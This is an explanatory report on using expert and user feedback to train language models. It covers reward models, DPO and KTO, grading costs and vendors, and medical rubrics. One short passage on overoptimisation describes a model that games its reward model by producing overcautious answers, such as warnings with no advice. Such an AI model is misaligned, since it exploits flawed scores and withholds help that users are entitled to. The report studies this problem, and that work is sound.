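# Expert and User Feedback for Aligning Language Models: Cost, Privacy and Reliability

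## What human feedback does in training, and who can give it

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing a text, a different skill from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from a large Meta model that had completed only this first stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then ran on about the governor of Florida, executive orders and a treaty on plant breeding. Developers therefore train the model further, partly using human feedback, meaning people's judgments of a model's answers. The best-known way of using this feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a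 model towards the answers that people's judgments favour.

For general-purpose assistants, the practice goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper acknowledged that the model had learned mostly the preferences of the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, so it matters a good deal who gives the feedback.

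Human feedback matters most where there is no other way to tell whether an answer is good. Developers now train heavily on checks that a program can do, such as verifying a sum or running code, but no comparable check exists for most advice to patients.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache while on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A advises against ibuprofen, explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. Answer B, which is shorter and friendlier, says an occasional ibuprofen is harmless if taken with food. The user may well prefer Answer B, although a doctor would see at once that it is dangerous.

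A doctor who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one has made a preference comparison. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no middle option, which ruled out ties. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers generally discard the degree of preference and train only on which answer was chosen. Comparisons became the standard form of feedback because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. Comparisons are also purely relative. If both answers had been dangerous, the doctor would have picked the less dangerous one, and the recorded preference would look the same.

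A thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote rates a single answer. It takes one click and requires no second answer for comparison, so it fits into an ordinary chat window. But it carries very little information, because a thumbs-down on answer B could be an objection to its medical advice, tone or length.

The rubric grade takes the most work. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, usually written by an expert. For the warfarin question, a doctor might award five points for a warning about bleeding, three for suggesting a safer painkiller and two for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, and deduct five for any claim that ibuprofen is safe. Answer A would then earn eight points out of ten, and answer B would earn minus five. The grade records what was wrong and how serious it was. Once the rubric is written, it can be applied by other people or by AI graders, which are language models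 that judge answers in place of a person.

Developers combine these forms of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Annotators answered set questions about a reply, such as whether it was a needless refusal or a stock phrase. They also picked the more engaging of two replies and rewrote poor ones.

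### From a choice to a score

The doctor's choice covers one question. To make it count for other questions, the developer feeds it, along with many thousands of others, into a reward model: a model that learns from human judgments to score new answers in people's place. A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered at its last layer so that it puts out a single number instead of a next word. Write r(A) for the number it gives answer A. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such scores into the probability that a judge will pick A:

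P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

Suppose the reward model starts with a bias towards friendly answers and gives r(A) = 0.2 and r(B) = 1.0. The gap is −0.8, so the formula gives a 31% chance that the doctor picks A. When the doctor does pick A, training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make that choice more probable. The adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, here 0.69, so worse predictions lead to larger adjustments. After many similar comparisons, the scores might be r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5. The gap is then 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and another choice of A leads to an adjustment proportional to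 only 0.27.

The language model then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google DeepMind in which the strength of the adjustment is essentially the probability that an answer would beat its rival, minus one half. With the scores above, answer A receives 0.73 − 0.5 = +0.23 and answer B receives −0.23. The model becomes slightly more likely to write something like A, and if training goes well, the change carries over to other drug combinations that no doctor looked at. A second term in the calculation penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, because a model trained on the score alone can lose other qualities, including grammar.

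Meta also used its reward model in a simpler method called rejection sampling. The developer generates several answers to a prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one if its score is high enough, and trains the language model to imitate it.

Many things affect a single score. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the judge's culture and the design of the interface. If most judges reward friendliness and only a few notice the bleeding risk, the score will mostly measure friendliness. Nie and colleagues tried to limit the problem by removing pairs whose two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score replies on those features.

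### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, works from the same comparisons and dispenses with the separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model as it was before this stage. For each pair, the method measures how much more probable answer A has become than it was under the frozen copy, does the same for answer B, and puts the difference where the Bradley-Terry formula had the difference in scores:

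P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the current model writes answer A, π₀(A) is the same probability for the frozen copy, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from that copy. At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the formula gives 0.5. Training raises the result for whichever answer the doctor chose. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the formula gives 0.53 when β is 0.1.

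Lambert writes that DPO performs slightly worse than full reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models use it anyway because it is much simpler. DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, the rejected one by more, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers nobody has judged.

DPO still needs pairs of answers, so it can't use a lone thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from single votes. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work describes how people weigh gains and losses from a reference point. KTO takes the same ratio as DPO for one answer and compares it with a reference point, which is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy. Training pushes the ratio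 above the reference point for an upvoted answer and below it for a downvoted one. Making every answer in the batch more probable achieves nothing, since the reference point rises too. Developers can also weight upvotes and downvotes differently when one is much rarer.

On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one judged answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model still won 63% of its contests against reference answers, compared with 60% for DPO. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that single votes did no worse. The experimenters created these votes by splitting existing comparisons into a "good" and a "bad" answer, rather than collecting them from real users. KTO also gives almost no weight to votes that strongly conflict with what the model already does. This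 is useful when a vote is accidental, but less so when it comes from the one doctor who spotted a mistake the model makes with great confidence.

### Why feedback goes stale

A reward model learns from the answers that judges saw. As training changes the language model, its answers may become unlike any of those, which makes the reward model's scores for them unreliable. For example, if cautious answers score well, the language model might eventually answer the warfarin question with three paragraphs of warnings and no advice. The reward model may still score this answer highly because no judge has ever rejected one like it. Researchers call this problem overoptimisation.

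Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reproduced overoptimisation in a simulation that used a large reward model in place of human judges. With a single round of judgments, hard training eventually drove the large reward model's scores for the answers below zero. Collecting new judgments on the latest model's answers in each round prevented that collapse, and it worked best when the experimenters also kept the old judgments. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The language model had only 410 million parameters, so these results don't show how many rounds a large developer would need.

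Developers of large models have seen the same decay. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a newer version of the language model, and the team collected comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest version before each new round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the part of Llama 3 that handles images, Meta also dropped batches that were too far from the current model, for example after the underlying model changed. Wolf and colleagues never changed the underlying model in their simulation, so their findings conflict less with Meta's practice than they seem to.

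Training can go wrong even with a steady supply of feedback. The reward model scored the twelfth version of Meta's character model above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but on 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In a week-long trial with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Asghari and colleagues updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 choices, they matched the result of collecting 200,000 all at once in advance. This tenfold saving is an upper estimate of what fresh answers alone would save with human judges, because part of the gain came from selecting the pairs on which the reward model was least certain, and a larger reward model made the choices in place of people.

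The rule has exceptions. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train several models on an automatic judge's judgments of either their own answers or a fixed collection of other models' answers. Llama-3 8B gained 9.45 points on a standard test from its own answers and 3.14 from the fixed collection. Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained 5.58 points from its own answers and 12.65 from the fixed collection. Once Zephyr had trained on the fixed collection, its own answers added 12.51 points, compared with 3.00 from the fixed collection. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs variety first and judgments of its own output later. The makers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, instead paired answers from a strong model with answers from a very weak one, on the theory that the contrast matters more than the source. For a developer with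 a capable model already in service, Sun's results favour judging that model's own answers, which change with every release.

Feedback is therefore a recurring expense. Developers usually buy it from data vendors, companies that recruit and manage paid graders. Lambert describes a typical small contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a large share of the first batches discarded while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

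### Who can judge

Paid experts, who have professional training in the subject of the answer, would catch the bleeding risk in answer B, but their time is so expensive that they can see only a small part of what a model writes. Reviewers are employees or contractors who read real user conversations to grade or label them. They see what people actually ask, in their own words, but this exposes private matters such as illness or debts to a stranger. Users judge for free, in great numbers and always on the current model's answers, but many cannot tell whether an answer is right, and some may vote dishonestly to change how the model behaves. The groups can overlap. A developer that hires doctors to read real medical conversations, for example, both pays for experts and exposes users' private information.

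Meta used several sources of feedback for its character models. Paid annotators and staff chatted with test versions, annotators judged conversations from real traffic after automatic checks for identifying details, and separate models learned to predict what users would do, such as giving a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues gave the annotators' comparisons the most weight because the users' signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, even though the goal was engaging conversation, which users can judge about as well as anyone. Users are less able to judge an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, because they asked the question without knowing the answer.

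## Estimating the cost of expert grading

A developer that wants doctors to judge its model's answers about warfarin can work out most of the bill with one multiplication:

labour cost = N × h × w × g

Here N is the number of items to judge, h is the hours one judgment takes, w is the hourly rate, and g is the number of graders who judge each item. The developer also pays for training the graders, for checking their work and for any work it discards. If it buys through a data vendor, the price includes the vendor's margin, which is the share that does not reach the graders. With a margin of one third, the developer pays $150 for every $100 that goes to a doctor.

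The developer decides how many items to have graded and how many graders to assign to each. The hourly rate depends on the market, and the time per item depends on the material. Public figures for both vary widely.

### Advertised rates

*The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs lists the median hourly rate each platform advertises on its public job board. The platforms are mostly data vendors and the recruiters who supply them. Between 7 November and 4 December 2026, the highest median for a single field was several times the lowest.

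| Field | Platforms compared | Lowest median | Highest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | 15 | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | 11 | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | 17 | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | 18 | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Hiring in different countries explains only part of the spread. For jobs open to US residents, the top platform's median in a typical kind of work was still 4.35 times the bottom platform's. Seniority presumably explains some of the rest, since adverts for nurses and cardiologists both count as medicine. Surge AI's median was $300 for law, medicine and finance together but $180 for finance alone, so the combined figure is a poor guide to what it offers a doctor.

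Individual adverts offer even higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer.

All of these are advertised rates, and figures for actual pay are scarce. "Up to $400" is the top of a range, and a median of adverts counts an unfilled post the same as one that hires a hundred people. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, one of the largest data vendors, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, equivalent to three and a half hours at $37 an hour or 45 minutes at $180. Without the hours worked, we can't calculate an hourly wage, but the average suggests that most contractors either work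 part-time or earn much less than the top advertised rates.

### Hours per judgment

Experts take a long time to judge long material. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work in 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation read a request and up to 17 reference files. They ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, such as slide decks or spreadsheets, and wrote detailed reasons for the ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which is unsurprising for tasks that take a professional about seven hours to do.

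OpenAI collected three pieces of work from each model for each of 220 tasks and gave each piece to three graders. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model and 13,860 for the seven models tested. At about an hour per comparison, this is about seven years of full-time work for one person. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the graders alone would cost $1.4 million. Patwardhan and colleagues list expense among the test's limitations and offer a cheaper AI grader, though not as a full substitute. Grading was also only part of the expert work. Each of the 1,320 tasks in the complete collection went through an average of five human reviews before any model attempted it.

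Medical comparisons took about half as long in *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare. Ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of clinical practice, judged answers to 795 questions. For each question, a physician spent about 30 minutes reading two answers and checking both against a detailed rubric. Two physicians judged each pair of answers independently, and a third, more senior one settled disagreements.

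The pay was $4 per comparison, or about $8 an hour. Geng and colleagues describe this as well above market rates for annotating text, but it is less than a quarter of the lowest platform median for medicine. If two physicians judged every question, the set took about 795 hours and cost roughly $6,400. The same hours would cost $29,000 at $37 an hour and $143,000 at $180. A developer can't count on finding physicians at $8 an hour, particularly if they must know another country's language, drug names and treatment guidelines.

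The project's training set covers 51,990 medical questions. Having one physician judge each question would have taken about 26,000 hours. Geng and colleagues instead had language models do most of the judging and used physicians to correct them.

The warfarin question is simpler than anything either project timed. Its two answers are short and differ on one important fact, so a doctor might choose between them in five minutes, at a sixth of the cost of a half-hour comparison. Writing a rubric for the question or marking each answer against one would take longer. A developer should therefore time a few dozen of its own items before relying on anyone else's average.

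### A worked budget

If each comparison takes a doctor half an hour, grading 10,000 medical comparisons takes 5,000 hours. That costs $185,000 at $37 an hour, or $900,000 at $180 an hour. These totals cover one doctor per comparison and exclude overhead.

Now suppose the developer wants two doctors to judge every pair and a third to settle their disagreements. If the first two disagree on 30% of pairs, close to the rate among GDPval's experts, the third doctor adds 1,500 hours. The developer also orders 1,000 extra pairs because it expects to throw that many away. It pays 50 doctors for five hours of training each, and a senior doctor for 100 hours of spot checks.

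| Running total | Hours | At $37 an hour | At $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor judges each pair | 5,000 | $185,000 | $900,000 |
| A second doctor judges each pair | 10,000 | $370,000 | $1,800,000 |
| A third doctor settles disagreements | 11,500 | $425,500 | $2,070,000 |
| Extra pairs cover discarded work | 12,650 | $468,050 | $2,277,000 |
| Training and spot checks | 13,000 | $481,000 | $2,340,000 |
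| Vendor's margin of one third | 13,000 | $721,500 | $3,510,000 |

The final price is 3.9 times the simple one, and each usable comparison costs about $72 or $351. The discards and the training hours are guesses, but the margin has a firmer basis. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a financial document that The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* revealed in July 2026. 茄子 (2026) summarised the document in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

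The easiest way to cut the cost is to use fewer graders. Using one doctor per pair reduces the bill by more than half, but the developer then can't tell when a doctor is careless or a question has no agreed answer. A compromise is to send only a sample of pairs to a second doctor. The hourly rate makes a bigger difference, almost fivefold between the two columns, but the cheapest platform may provide less experienced doctors.

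At these prices, having doctors make the roughly 20,000 choices in Asghari and colleagues' efficient method would cost between $1.4 million and $7 million. The 200,000 choices in the older approach would cost ten times as much.

### How a purchase runs

Few developers recruit thousands of doctors themselves. Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, reports that vendors cannot find enough experts to meet demand. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a small newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. They also often discount the first batches to win larger orders later, so the price of a trial is a poor guide to the price of the full job.

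The two sides then agree on written instructions for the graders, including priorities and rules for awkward cases. For drug questions, the instructions might need a rule on whether an answer that correctly advises against ibuprofen but names no warning signs is better than one that lists the signs but gets the paracetamol dose wrong. Without a rule, doctors will decide differently, and the developer will pay for conflicting grades.

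Vendors book their experts weeks or months ahead, especially in sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding. A developer whose new model is late therefore can't easily postpone the grading. It may have to have the experts grade an older model's answers or lose its booking.

Lambert describes a small six-week contract that costs about $500,000. The data arrives weekly, and much of the early data is discarded. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. At the prices in the worked budget, $500,000 would buy about 6,900 usable medical comparisons at the low rate or 1,400 at the high rate.

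Weekly batches help only a team that can train on each one and measure the result within days. A team that can't do this cannot tell the vendor what to change, and the contract keeps running. In the contract's last weeks, the team may be paying for comparisons between answers from a model it already distrusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

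Lambert reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms also often forbid buyers to publish what they make from the data, which is a serious obstacle for developers that release their models openly. Few buyers discuss their contracts in public, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

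### The vendors

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now supplies graders, rubrics and tests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* describes a workforce that ranges from lawyers and doctors to cooks and osteopaths, whom the company screens with AI-run video interviews and binds to secrecy. In November 2026, its chief executive announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and put its network at more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The company pays 30,000 contractors each day, so the five million figure is best understood as the number of people it could call on.

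According to the July document, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. If the margin on grading were 56%, a developer would pay $227 for every $100 that reached a doctor, compared with $149 at 33%. But Mercor attributes the expected rise to growth and a changing mix of business, so the margin on plain grading may rise less.

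Scale AI led the market before Mercor's rise. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Several customers reportedly left Scale AI that month, and some of their business may have gone to Mercor (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Ownership matters to buyers because a vendor sees their prompts and grading instructions, which reveal what they want their next model to do. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor later lost Meta's business because of a security breach.

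Handshake spent most of its 12 years as a job site for college graduates, so it already had access to people with degrees when it moved into AI training. Surge AI specialises in preference comparisons and other expert judgments. Advisor Perspectives puts Surge AI's 2025 valuation at $25 billion.

These companies increasingly sell more than people's judgments. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated office software for training models on tasks. A program can often check whether the model completed the task, so the buyer needs fewer graders. Vendors' revenue therefore overstates what developers spend on expert grading, and no public source separates that spending from the rest.

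### Estimates of total spending

News reports usually give a vendor's annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing business, this figure is well above the money actually received. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, but its revenue averaged about $100 million a month over the first half of the year, or $1.2 billion at an annual rate. Such figures also cover everything customers pay, including the part that goes to the experts, so they are suitable for estimating developers' spending even though they overstate the vendor's own earnings.

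At $4 million a day, Mercor would pay its contractors about $1.5 billion a year. That is close to two-thirds of $2 billion, or $1.3 billion, which suggests that the June figure is about right. The two figures are not fully independent, though, because both come from a company that spent the summer seeking investors.

The Information reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training is nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026. It cites two unnamed people familiar with the company's finances, so outsiders cannot check the figure or the sources' motives.

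*A Stargate for Data*, an essay by willdepue, gives the only estimate for the whole market, about $7 billion a year across all vendors, but offers no basis for the number. Mercor and Handshake account for about $3 billion, which would leave $4 billion for Surge AI, Scale AI and many smaller companies. That is possible, but the public figures are not enough to confirm it. The essay argues for a vast national effort to collect data and predicts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030, so willdepue has a reason to prefer a high starting figure. The essay also forecasts more than tenfold growth by 2030, which would guarantee only $70 billion.

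Part of the demand comes from China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, though this sum also covers services other than grading. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers.

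### How much the spending matters

Researchers disagree about whether experts' judgments are a main driver of progress in AI or a modest line in the budget. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computing power for training. They added up the estimated revenues of vendors including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. Scale AI's revenue, about $870 million, was by far the best documented. They compared this total with the combined published computing costs of six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

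The two totals cover different things. The computing costs include only the final training runs that produced the released models, not the construction of data centres or earlier experiments and abandoned attempts. The vendors' revenues include a full year's work for every customer, whether the data was used in a final model, used in a failed experiment or discarded. Adding the experiments to the computing total or removing the unused data from the labelling total would make the totals more comparable, and either change would lower the ratio.

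Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor's rise from a tiny base and don't expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure is hard to accept as a measure of the whole market. Scale AI alone earned $870 million in 2024. If the other vendors were small, 88-fold growth would mean that all the vendors together earned little more than $10 million in 2023, and that total would not be vastly higher if the others were large. An average of the companies' separate growth rates, pulled up by Mercor's, would explain the figure better.

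The same post gives two smaller cases in which developers published their training costs. MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. Zhu and Kang assume that each example would cost $100 if a person made it, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of computing, while its 600 examples would cost an estimated $60,000. Even if the assumed price were ten times too high, the data would still cost more than the computing in both cases. But these are estimates of what human work would have cost. MiniMax did not disclose what it paid, and some of its examples may have come from other models. The high estimates could equally well explain why developers try so hard to avoid buying human work.

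The opposing view is that researchers' salaries and the computing power for their experiments cost far more than labelling. This is compatible with Zhu and Kang's ratio. For example, if a company spent $100 million on its final training run, $310 million on labelling and $3 billion on researchers and experiments, labelling would cost 3.1 times as much as the final run but make up 9% of the total.

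One estimate on this side is that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on experts who make or label individual pieces of data were held to about $100 million a year. This is a personal judgment with no published calculation behind it, and it still allows expert data to matter considerably. Mercor alone took in about $560 million from model developers in half a year. At that rate, ten developers splitting the total equally would each pay $112 million a year, before paying any other vendor. The limit would therefore force the largest buyers to make real cuts, and a slowdown of 15 or 20% would be a large loss in exchange for saving a small part of the budget.

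Three arguments support the low estimate. First, AI models are becoming good at producing training data, so better data need not require more human labour. Second, much labelling requires sound general judgment but does not require the grader to know more than the model. Third, skill seems to carry over between fields, since Anthropic's models keep improving at mathematics and security even though the company does not appear to employ many mathematicians or security experts as graders.

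*A Stargate for Data* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same two fields. It attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in security to concentrated work on collecting the right data, and argues that models would be as good at accounting or many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally thorough data for them. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The essay counts dedicated research teams and specially built practice tasks as part of the data effort, while the low estimate counts the science of making better data as research and caps only the payments to people who produce or label data piece by piece.

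Mathematics and security are also the easier cases, because a program can check a proof or test an attack on a computer system. Success there is weak evidence that a model will learn to recognise a dangerous answer about warfarin without a doctor's help. A developer can test this on its own model by buying a few hundred comparisons from doctors and counting how often the model's choices differ from theirs. At the prices in the worked budget, 300 comparisons would cost between $22,000 and $105,000, if a vendor would accept such a small order.

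## Using fewer expert hours

Developers can save a doctor's time by reusing the doctor's work, for example by having an AI grader apply a rubric that the doctor wrote. They can also have an AI grader judge most answers while the doctor checks a sample, or use an algorithm to pick the few answers on which the doctor's judgment would teach the model most. Each method uses a machine for some decisions the doctor would otherwise make, so the saving depends on how accurate those decisions are.

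### Writing a rubric once

A rubric can be reused with every later version of the model. The best-known collection of medical rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians and released in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

For each conversation, physicians listed what a good reply should include and what it should avoid, and gave each item between −10 and +10 points. In two examples quoted in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. HealthBench also has 34 general "consensus" criteria for situations that recur across conversations, such as emergencies.

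The AI grader, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides only whether the reply meets that criterion. The score follows from these verdicts:

score = total points of the criteria the reply meets ÷ total positive points available

OpenAI checked the grader on the 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 of the physicians made 60,896 judgments of whether a reply met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), matched or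 beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random 3,000 of the judgments and measured 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians, so the result does not depend on OpenAI's model. But all these checks cover only the general criteria, not the criteria for single conversations, which contain most of the drug names and doses.

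Reusing an expert-written benchmark can save many expert hours. Agnoli and colleagues had no clinical training and paid no physicians, but they used HealthBench to evaluate the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026, they collected summaries for 3,474 HealthBench questions and had GPT-4.1 grade them on 41,180 criteria. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points.

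Researchers can sometimes reuse work that experts have already done. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned instructors' solutions to 238 business school cases into rubrics for 615 questions.

AI models can also draft the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines differ. A model proposed changes to the criteria and cited Japanese sources. Specialists accepted its proposal for 80.7% of criteria, kept a plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. The model started from physicians' criteria, though, and mostly added detail. Deleting or splitting criteria and changing their points still required a doctor.

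The Japanese team also found mistakes in the original rubrics. One deducted 8 points for correct first aid, and another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. A grader that follows instructions perfectly will repeat such mistakes on every answer.

### Errors that the rubric doesn't mention

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. If answer A to the warfarin question recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, it would still earn eight points out of ten on the rubric described earlier, because no criterion mentions the dose.

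In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics miss medical errors. They took a model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each, and scored both versions with the original rubric. Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The most common result under the rubric was still a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer won 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as a blood pressure target set slightly too high, were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

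Criteria that name a specific fact work best. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. On the hardest errors, the rubrics' preference for the correct answer fell from 79% to 66%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%.

A grader can also look up each claim in an answer. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, and the grader flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but no one had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. A developer could use such a tool to decide which answers a doctor should read, but it flags too many answers to replace the doctor.

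### Judging the grader by how well experts agree

If an AI grader judges most answers and experts judge a sample, the developer needs to know how much agreement between them to expect. Experts sometimes disagree with each other, so the grader can't be expected to match them every time. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the AI grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI excluded some tasks from its automatic grading service because the grader could not handle them.

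Borgohain and Mariathas report that both kinds of agreement range from 55% to 75% on HealthBench. These figures are probably macro F1 scores for different themes, since the physicians disagreed on only 22.5% of cases overall.

Hisada and colleagues compared nine AI graders with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria, and the best grader was probably about as accurate as one physician. All nine scored higher than the physicians did against each other (0.85 for the best grader, 0.76 for the physicians), but the graders had an easier comparison. The study measured each grader against a final verdict, reached after a panel had settled the physicians' disagreements, and each physician against one other, equally fallible physician. Two physicians who each match the final verdict 86% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree with each other only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

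Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement between physicians in HealthBench and ruled out several obvious ones. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but no more than 7% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty, answer length and the wording of the criterion explained little. The remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts came from the particular combination of question, answer, criterion and physician.

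The clearest cause was missing information. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something they needed, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician saw the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

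A developer can therefore remove some disagreement cheaply before paying a third doctor to settle it. If a test question doesn't give the patient's age or other medicines, the developer can add them. It can't add them to a real user's question, but it can tell the doctors whether a good answer should ask for them.

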